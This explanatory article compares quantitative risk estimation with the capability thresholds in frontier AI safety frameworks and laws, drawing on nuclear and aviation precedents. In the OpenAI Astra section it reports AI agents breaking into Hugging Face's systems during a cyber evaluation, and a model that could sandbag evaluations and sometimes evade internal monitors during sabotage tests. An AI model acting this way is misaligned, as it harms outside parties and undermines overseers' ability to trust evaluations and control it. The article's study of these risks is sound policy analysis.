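# Quantitative risk estimation and indicators in frontier AI risk management frameworks

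## What is a quantitative risk estimate, and how does it differ from a capability test?

Quantitative risk estimation means putting numbers on how likely a harm is and how large it would be. US nuclear regulators took it up in the 1970s and aviation regulators in the 1980s. Researchers now want to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which might help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, or might escape their operators' control. The companies that develop these models mostly measure what a model can do instead. They give it tasks under controlled conditions, often a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a common scoring rule), and promise stronger safeguards once it does well enough.

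A developer sets out these promises in a frontier safety framework, a published document stating which model risks it tracks and what it will do when they grow. A few companies already had frameworks by May 2024, when 16 developers at a summit in Seoul accepted the pledges in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a framework explaining how it would measure its models' risks and setting thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless mitigated. The UK government announced that a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below the thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

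The Seoul pledges concern risk, but the thresholds that developers then wrote mostly describe capabilities. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five of the longest-standing frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the thresholds tended to be qualitative and were only implicitly connected to likelihood and severity. It remained unclear how a test result translated into a level of risk.

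### Hazard, risk and the basic equation

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a dangerous model capability or the radioactive fuel in a reactor. Risk combines the likelihood that harm occurs over a stated period with the severity of that harm, which an analyst may count in deaths, injuries or money. The general standard ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the narrower definition in the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, based on the probability and severity of harm, because the main aim here is to protect people.

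One hazard can lead to several harms, each with its own likelihood. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) illustrated this with driving. An American's yearly chance of being injured in a car accident was then about one in 130, and of being killed about one in 4,000. National totals, about 1.5 million injuries and 55,000 deaths a year, were more useful to someone planning highways.

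To calculate a risk, an analyst multiplies three terms. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, take the frequency of the events that set a harmful sequence going, the probability that the whole sequence then runs to its end, and the size of the resulting harm. For deliberate misuse this becomes:

risk (harm per year) = attempts per year × probability that an attempt completes the chain of events × harm per completed chain

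Suppose criminal groups attack a region's small clinics with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| Situation | Attacks per year | Probability of success | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers make no use of AI | 200 | 5% | $400,000 | $4 million |
| A new model makes each attack more skilful | 200 | 8% | $400,000 | $6.4 million |
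| The model also saves labour, so the groups attack more often | 300 | 8% | $400,000 | $9.6 million |
| The clinics respond with offline backups | 300 | 8% | $100,000 | $2.4 million |

The $4 million in the first row is the baseline risk, the estimated risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. Uplift is the increase over that baseline due to access to the model, and it reaches $5.6 million in the third row. Better attacks alone account for less than half of that uplift. A test of the model's hacking skill would give the same score in the last three rows, even though the expected loss ranges from $2.4 million to $9.6 million.

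An expected loss is an average, so it can hide rare but severe losses. An attack attempted once in ten years, with a 4% chance of success and a billion dollars of damage if it succeeds, also comes to $4 million a year. Most years would have no loss, but about once in 250 years the loss would be a billion dollars. Murray and colleagues therefore want estimates to give the spread of possible outcomes, so that an analyst can state the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum. A limit on that probability is a risk threshold. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards, regardless of the loss that ability would produce.

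### What a capability score leaves out

A benchmark score contains no information about who would misuse a model, how often they would try, which targets they would choose or how well those targets are defended. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, therefore treats capabilities as sources of risk and uses the word "risk" only for what emerges when capabilities meet real attackers and real weaknesses. The paper distinguishes several ways a model can add to the danger of cyberattacks. It can raise the chance that a single step succeeds, let an attacker run more attacks in the same time, enable people who lacked the skill to carry out attacks, or help coordinate the stages of a complicated operation. A test made up of hacking problems bears most directly on the first of these. The others depend largely on how many people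 use the model and what they do with it.

A high capability score overstates the danger where nobody with the motive has access, or where the targets are hard to reach. A low score can understate it because, as Murray and colleagues point out, a capability that is below the level of concern on its own may reach that level when combined with another. The score is also an imperfect measure of ability. One benchmark may draw on several skills, so a rise in the total does not show which of them improved. Test designers also struggle to reproduce real tasks, which often have vague aims and outcomes that are hard to score.

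Capability tests are still needed. Developers can run them before release, when no record of harm exists, and the results provide evidence for the middle term of the equation. If a model cannot help with any step of an attack, even when testers do their best to draw the ability out, it adds nothing to that attack's baseline risk, regardless of how many attackers there are. Jackson and colleagues accordingly describe benchmarks as most useful for showing whether a capability exists. But as models improve, more of them pass the tests, and a pass gives little guidance on how much harm will follow. Quantitative risk models use test scores as one input, a proxy for some of the numbers in the equation.

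### Words, bands and numbers

Analysts can state a risk with three degrees of precision. A qualitative estimate uses words. For example, a framework may set its threshold where a model would give "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues accept that this phrase identifies the right concern, but it lacks the numbers a regulator would need to enforce it consistently. Two careful assessors could disagree over whether the same evidence showed meaningful uplift, and they would have no agreed way to settle the matter.

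Semi-quantitative estimates sort likelihood and severity into bands. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have proposed such a scheme for AI, with bands that span orders of magnitude and a matrix of ten risk levels. An assessor only has to decide whether, for example, the chance of an event is closer to one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Fully quantitative estimates give a value or a distribution. Murray and colleagues give the example that if a model scores above some level on a benchmark, "we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

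Proponents' best argument for numerical estimates is that events can contradict them. If forecasters predict a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses stay flat, the forecast looks wrong and they have something to correct, whereas a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is compatible with almost any outcome. However, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues warn that a numerical score can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when decision-makers use it to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources.

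Civil aviation expresses the likelihood of a failure in both words and numbers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began attaching probabilities to its verbal terms in 1982, and *System Design and Analysis* (2024) contains the current version. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it has to be. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing counts as catastrophic and must be "extremely improbable". This means that nobody expects it to occur during the entire service life of all aircraft of the type, and that its average probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

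Writers on AI risk often cite this limit as a model for their own field, but they tend to make it sound stricter than it is. Murray and colleagues equate it with one catastrophic event in 114,155 aircraft years, which is a billion hours of continuous flying. But the FAA applies the limit separately to each catastrophic failure condition, and a large aircraft has many. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from an overall objective of less than one accident in ten million hours from all systems together. Engineers assume that about 100 failure conditions could cause a fatal accident, which leaves one in a billion hours for each. An AI regulator that adopted this limit would also have to decide whether it applied to one attack scenario, one model or the whole industry.

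The FAA also does not rely on the number alone. With narrow exceptions, it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. It generally does not accept a calculation by itself as showing that a failure is extremely improbable, because both the inputs and the methods are uncertain. Engineering judgement must support the same conclusion.

### Where the tools come from

The *Reactor Safety Study* was the first large application of the methods that AI researchers now adapt. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose regulatory successor published the final report. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, found Rasmussen's plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared attempt it. The study could not estimate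 how often cores melt by counting past cases, because commercial reactors of the relevant kind had run for some 200 reactor-years without one. That record was too short to prove much. Even if a core melted once in every 100 reactor-years on average, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing no melted core in 200 reactor-years.

Rasmussen's team worked around the missing data by breaking the accident into parts. Engineers had no failure records for meltdowns, but they had them for pumps and valves. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether emergency cooling works and then whether the containment building holds. A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event, such as the failure of emergency cooling, to the combinations of broken pumps and human mistakes that could cause it. In an invented example, if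 cooling is lost only when two pumps both fail, and each fails one time in ten, the fault tree gives a probability of one in 100. If pipes burst once in 1,000 reactor-years, the event tree then gives a frequency for the whole accident of once in 100,000 reactor-years. Those are the first two terms of the risk equation. The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently, and a flood that disabled both would make the true risk of an accident much higher.

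The team added up such paths and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors it expected by about 1980. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the NRC's historian Tom Wellock, a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the "soothing tones" of an executive summary that left out how uncertain the probabilities were. The commission disavowed the summary. Two months later, in 1979, a small loss of coolant and operator error destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. The team's study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The method had been more reliable at finding weak points than at proving reactors safe, and regulators slowly returned to it. By 1982 the commission's chairman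 considered it important for licensing and for setting research priorities.

Cybersecurity has its own version, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). Like the basic equation, it breaks a cyber risk into parts: the frequency of threat events, the vulnerability of the target and the magnitude of the loss. The analyst estimates a range for each. Jackson and colleagues consider FAIR the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk. But its designers assumed human attackers with fairly stable habits, and it cannot trace how a particular AI capability makes a particular route of attack possible.

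### When failures cannot be listed in advance

All these methods require someone to list in advance, at least in outline, the ways things can go wrong. Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove its list was complete, but physics helped it narrow the search. The team knew where the radioactivity in a plant was, and it knew that any accident, however strange, had to melt the fuel to cause a large release. It also understood what could melt the fuel.

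According to Jackson and colleagues, classical risk assessment needs such a narrow passage, and frontier general-purpose AI systems don't have one. People use the same model for an open-ended range of purposes, new versions can shift the probabilities suddenly, and the outcome depends on human behaviour and the model's setting. Attackers and defenders also adapt to what the model makes possible.

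Aviation faces a smaller version of this difficulty. The FAA exempts certain cabin safety equipment from the probability requirement because too many factors can lead to an evacuation to calculate the odds. It accepts particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. AI risk researchers have mostly continued to make estimates, but with narrower claims. Murray and colleagues select representative scenarios by attacker, target and method of attack, and do not claim that their approach suits diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. Such a model's estimate of yearly loss applies only to the scenarios its builders chose, so they need a separate argument for how much of the danger those scenarios cover.

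## What do developers' frameworks and the law now require to be measured?

Developers' frameworks mostly require them to measure what a model can do and then judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The frameworks contain some numbers, usually in the definition of severe harm. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that none set a maximum acceptable probability for such harm. The European Union's code of practice calls for estimates of both probability and severity, although these can be given in words.

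The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the two steps most frameworks follow. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. First, a model crosses an enabling capability threshold, a level of ability that could lead to extreme harm if the model were released without extra safeguards. The developer then adds safeguards and decides whether the model is acceptable to release or train further. Test scores mainly help determine whether a model has crossed the capability threshold. The release decision also depends on how well the safeguards work and how well society could withstand an attack, which are both harder to measure.

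### What triggers action at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a capability only if it can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. A danger that nobody yet knows how to test therefore goes on a secondary list for further research, which includes sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test).

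Each tracked category in OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place while still developing it. Nearly all the thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. For example, a model has High biological capability if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. The framework does not define how much assistance is meaningful.

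The exception is Critical self-improvement, which a model reaches if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. The framework's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks for the same step in 2024. OpenAI calls this threshold a lagging indicator. By the time anyone could confirm it, research would have been running at five times its former speed for months. OpenAI therefore added a verbal alternative, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which should give earlier warning.

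Before a release, OpenAI also runs automated evaluations, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The framework does not give these scores. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests and give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a way to get better performance from the model.

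OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. The group relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so no score automatically determines its decision. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

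### How OpenAI judged Astra

The clearest example of this process is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

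OpenAI tightened its controls before it had proof that Astra was Critical, which was sensible because the Critical threshold also applies during development. If it had waited for proof, it would have spent the intervening weeks training and testing a possibly Critical model under weaker controls.

OpenAI made the designation firm on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that the test has become too easy, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra took control of the target far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it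 also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but OpenAI still had to judge whether it met the threshold. The examples it published involve one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and to flaws of "all severity levels". OpenAI made the more cautious judgement, but another company could have concluded from the same results that its model was still High. The published reasoning contains no estimate of how many attacks would follow from a release or what they would cost, and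 the framework does not require one.

The decision to release also depended on a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI reported that when testers tried to get round the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low.

### OpenAI's changes after the summer

The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in some training and promised to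 "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, still using the 2025 thresholds.

The release exposed a gap in the framework, which has no threshold for how much monitorability a model may lose. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It could underperform in evaluations undetected when testers instructed it to, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, but all capability scores are less reliable when a model can hide its ability.

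OpenAI's later changes dealt with this problem more directly. At the end of September it published guidelines for safer training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the company described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release.

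OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a numerical limit for the whole industry. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to cross certain levels of perplexity until they can monitor their models well enough, as *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, the small unit of text that it processes. The formula is:

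perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be eight. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want the first threshold to concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, with perplexity used alongside other evaluations. Any developer can calculate perplexity, although they would have to agree on the test text and allow for differences in how models divide text into tokens. But perplexity measures general ability, so it is even less directly related to harm than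 a hacking benchmark, and a limit based on it would slow development without anyone having to estimate a particular risk.

### Verbal and numerical triggers at other companies

Most other frameworks also use words rather than numbers. The table gives the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, with OpenAI's for comparison. Anthropic has since replaced its version.

| Framework | What triggers action | Numbers | Evidence |
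|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability in a tracked category | One trigger, for self-improvement | Automated tests, then expert assessment |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Capability thresholds that lead to higher safety levels | Mostly verbal | Tests at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Critical Capability Levels | Mostly verbal | Model tests and outside information, such as the company's progress in automating research |
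| Meta, 2025 | Ability to "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe | Mostly verbal | Tests of the abilities each scenario requires |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk of mass-casualty misuse, or of loss of control | Size of harm, and limits on some test results | Tests of refusals and honesty |

Google DeepMind ties its capability levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". It describes its levels for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as exploratory and sets no criteria for acceptable risk for them. It does link its capability levels to graded information security standards from the research organisation RAND, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 50% on numerical security thresholds for doing so. Only one other company scored above zero on that measure.

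Meta starts from outcomes. One of its scenarios is a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, carried out either quickly or for much less than criminals charge for such services. The ability that would enable this attack is solving complex hacking puzzles at a professional level. The scenario is closer to a risk model than a capability threshold alone, since it specifies a target and a result. However, Meta's trigger applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. If a rival's model could already do the same, Meta's could fall below the threshold even if it added to the number of attackers.

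xAI changed its use of numbers between versions. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version of August 2025. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's limits on cyber tests. The final version does set numerical conditions for release: a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and must lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. These figures concern how the model behaves and whether its safeguards work, so they do not limit what it is able to do.

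Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, used a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack as a trigger. One advantage over "meaningful uplift" is that assessors who disagree are at least estimating the same quantity. The trigger also connects to the basic risk equation, since attackers with a fixed budget could afford up to ten times as many attempts. Assessors still have to estimate the cost of an attack with and without the model, and they can't get either figure from a benchmark score.

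### Anthropic's move to Risk Reports

Anthropic took a different approach in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which came into effect on 24 February 2026. Under the earlier policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold had to meet a higher AI Safety Level (ASL), a package of security and deployment measures. Anthropic made this commitment before it knew what the measures for more capable models would be. Stelling and colleagues found that it had described the measures in detail for ASL-2, but only as broad outcomes for ASL-3, and had not set security or deployment standards for ASL-4.

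Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report describes what the company's models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place, and assesses the overall level of risk. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic sets out its plans for improving safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap.

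A Risk Report should be more informative than a list of thresholds because it has to assess capabilities and safeguards together and reach one conclusion. That conclusion can still be verbal rather than numerical, as in Anthropic's ratings of alignment risk. Publishing reports also gives the company a regular occasion to disclose that attackers have bypassed a safeguard. However, the new policy gives readers less assurance about what the company will do if the risk is high. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

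### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI tested the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover four areas of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each company received a mark from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that its framework did not mention the practice. One researcher made the first assessment in each area and two others reviewed all the marks.

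Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, while Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible demands do not fully explain the low scores. Its lowest score across the four areas would have been 39%, in risk analysis, which includes thresholds and indicators.

Companies scored especially poorly on risk tolerance, the total level of risk a company commits not to exceed. Meta led with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Several companies had described outcomes they wanted to prevent, and Meta earned 75% on that criterion, but none had paired a size of harm with a probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, leaves open whether the company would accept a one in 100 chance of it each year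 or one in a million.

The study also looked at key risk indicators (KRIs), which are measurable proxies for the level of risk, such as benchmark scores, and key control indicators (KCIs), which are proxies for how well safeguards work. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical KRI thresholds, and ten scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled. No company scored above 10% for numerical KCI thresholds on safeguards against misuse. This seems harsh on xAI, which set a numerical limit of one answer in 20 restricted queries.

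No company scored above 50% for showing that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. This is a serious gap, because even a precise benchmark limit is arbitrary if nobody has estimated how much harm to expect from a model that scores just below it.

The scores measure whether a document contains a commitment, so a company could do well by making good promises it ignores, or badly because its careful practices are private. The standard draws on industries that have managed risk for decades and comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of this study. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. Other rankings produce a different order. AI Lab Watch, which considers a broader range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. The finding that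 the frameworks lack probabilities is more reliable than the ranking, since anyone can check it by reading them.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

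These limits are much lower than OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, and companies and governments differ widely on the point:

| Definition | People harmed | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds |
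| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

A cyberattack that cost $5 billion could be catastrophic under the California law but fall far short of severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI handles the difference by keeping a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

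SB 53 does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material". The phrase could cover a one in 1,000 chance or exclude it, and developers choose their own thresholds. The law's main sanction is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and vague language makes one harder to prove. For example, it is easier to show that a developer broke a promise that fewer than 1% of attacks on its safeguards will succeed than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. The fines could therefore discourage the precise commitments that would make frameworks more useful.

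New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 set a higher casualty threshold than California's law, at 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the same $1 billion threshold for damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to the California law. Developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These reports could eventually help with risk estimation, because analysts have very few records of real harm to check their forecasts against.

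The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most demanding measurement requirements of the three. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk. For each systemic risk, a signatory must build scenarios and model how the harm could come about. It must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, using model evaluations and other information, such as past incidents and expert opinion.

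The signatory must also decide whether the risk is acceptable, normally by defining risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the signatory may add risk estimates or other measures. It must justify its choice and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that turn out weaker than expected.

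The duty to estimate the probability and severity of harm goes beyond what the companies had promised in their own frameworks. The Code calls for state-of-the-art methods without naming any, and its examples of an estimate include verbal ratings such as "moderate" as well as numerical ranges. It does not specify an acceptable probability of harm, which benchmarks to use or how large the margin should be, so two companies could comply while accepting very different levels of danger. A regulator can still ask how a developer arrived at "moderate", and the developer must be able to cite more than a test score.

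### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

Developers set their thresholds in terms of capabilities for practical reasons. The Frontier Model Forum argues that efforts to quantify AI risk are still at an early stage, and that existing numerical estimates often rest on expert opinion. The frameworks also have to cover abilities that no model yet has. A capability threshold gives developers a concrete point at which to act before harm occurs, and spares them from building strong safeguards for models that don't need them.

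The case for capability thresholds is strongest when they serve as a first warning, since developers can run capability tests before release. But the thresholds leave more to judgement than their concreteness suggests, as OpenAI's decision on Astra showed. The Forum's own account of the release decision includes safeguards and society's resilience, so developers already have to judge the risk at that point, usually without writing down the numbers.

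Developers must also decide what to compare a model's risk with. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, keeps the standard the same over time, but a cautious developer may fall behind less careful rivals. The alternative is to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 7%, no single increase is large, but together they nearly double the risk. The Forum calls this "risk creep" and regards the choice of baseline as unresolved.

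Several companies make their safeguards partly conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Whether Google adopts the measures in its framework depends partly on whether others adopt them. These clauses are understandable in a competitive industry, but they make it harder to predict how much risk a company will tolerate.

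The Forum accepts that developers should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable, and it calls for public debate about acceptable risks and benefits. By 2025, developers' frameworks had made little provision for outside input. Stelling and colleagues gave almost every company 0% for seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 10%, for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums.

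## How is a tolerable level of risk turned into thresholds on indicators?

A company that commits to keeping the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack below 1% a year cannot test a model for that chance directly, so it needs limits on things it can measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), written mostly by SaferAI staff, proposes a way to derive those limits, adapted from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, then divides it among the different risks its models pose. For each risk, it sets a threshold for what the model can do and a matching threshold for how well the safeguards must work.

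### Setting a tolerance and dividing it

Campos and colleagues prefer to express a risk tolerance as a probability, a severity and a period, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. If the severity is hard to measure, they accept a described scenario instead, as long as it has a probability. One of their examples is a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The wording of the scenario matters as much as the number, because "damage" could mean a brief power cut in one town or the failure of a national grid.

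The developer then divides its total risk tolerance among different capabilities. A company that wants to build a strong coding model might allocate much of its tolerance to the risk of cyberattacks, since coding skills also help attackers, and accept very little biological risk. Campos and colleagues want experts to advise on this division, taking into account each capability's benefits and the model's purpose.

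For example, a hypothetical company might tolerate a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe of a given size. It could divide this into 1% for cyberattacks, 0.7% for biological weapons and 0.3% for loss of control. If it stays within all three limits, the chance of at least one such catastrophe cannot exceed 2%, even if the risks are linked. The limits can be added together only because they all refer to harm of the same size.

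The different harms from frontier AI are hard to add up. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether traditional ways of combining risks would work for these harms, which range from financial losses and deaths to manipulation and discrimination. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a simpler precedent from spaceflight, where US regulators merged three limits on launch hazards into one. A combined limit allows an operator to accept more of one hazard if it reduces another. This is reasonable for rocket launches because regulators can measure each hazard in expected casualties, but no such common unit exists for a bioweapon attack and a privacy violation.

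One company's risk budget also does not cover the total risk to society. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. If ten developers each had an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 9.6%. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual focus on individual companies for this reason. A regulator with a limit for the whole industry would have to divide it among competitors, who would all have reasons to ask for a larger share.

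### Pairing capabilities with safeguards

Once a developer has a budget for a risk, it sets thresholds on key risk indicators (KRIs), such as benchmark scores, and key control indicators (KCIs), such as the success rate of a safeguard. Campos and colleagues combine these into if-then rules: if a model reaches a certain KRI threshold, its safeguards must reach the corresponding KCI threshold. A developer that cannot meet the KCI threshold must pause development until it can.

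The invented company above has allotted 1% a year to cyberattacks, and this becomes its tolerance for that risk. Suppose its model would pose a 5% yearly risk without safeguards. The company can work out how much of this unmitigated risk its safeguards have to remove:

share of risk to remove = 1 − (tolerance ÷ unmitigated risk)

If the tolerable risk is 1% and the unmitigated risk is 5%, safeguards must remove 1 − (1% ÷ 5%), or 80%, of the risk. If a more capable model raises the unmitigated risk to 20%, they must remove 95%. The share of risk they can let through falls by a factor of four, from a fifth to a twentieth.

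The same formula works in any direction, so fixing two of the quantities determines the third:

| What the company fixes | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1% tolerance and 5% unmitigated risk | Safeguards must remove at least 80% |
| 1% tolerance and 20% unmitigated risk | Safeguards must remove at least 95% |
| 1% tolerance and safeguards that remove 80% | Unmitigated risk must not exceed 5% |
| 20% unmitigated risk and safeguards that remove 80% | The company is accepting a 4% risk |

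The last row also applies to a company that has never stated a tolerance. It accepts a 4% risk when it releases the model, whether or not anyone has calculated it. Campos and colleagues argue that AI developers currently set their tolerance implicitly, through their choice of safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

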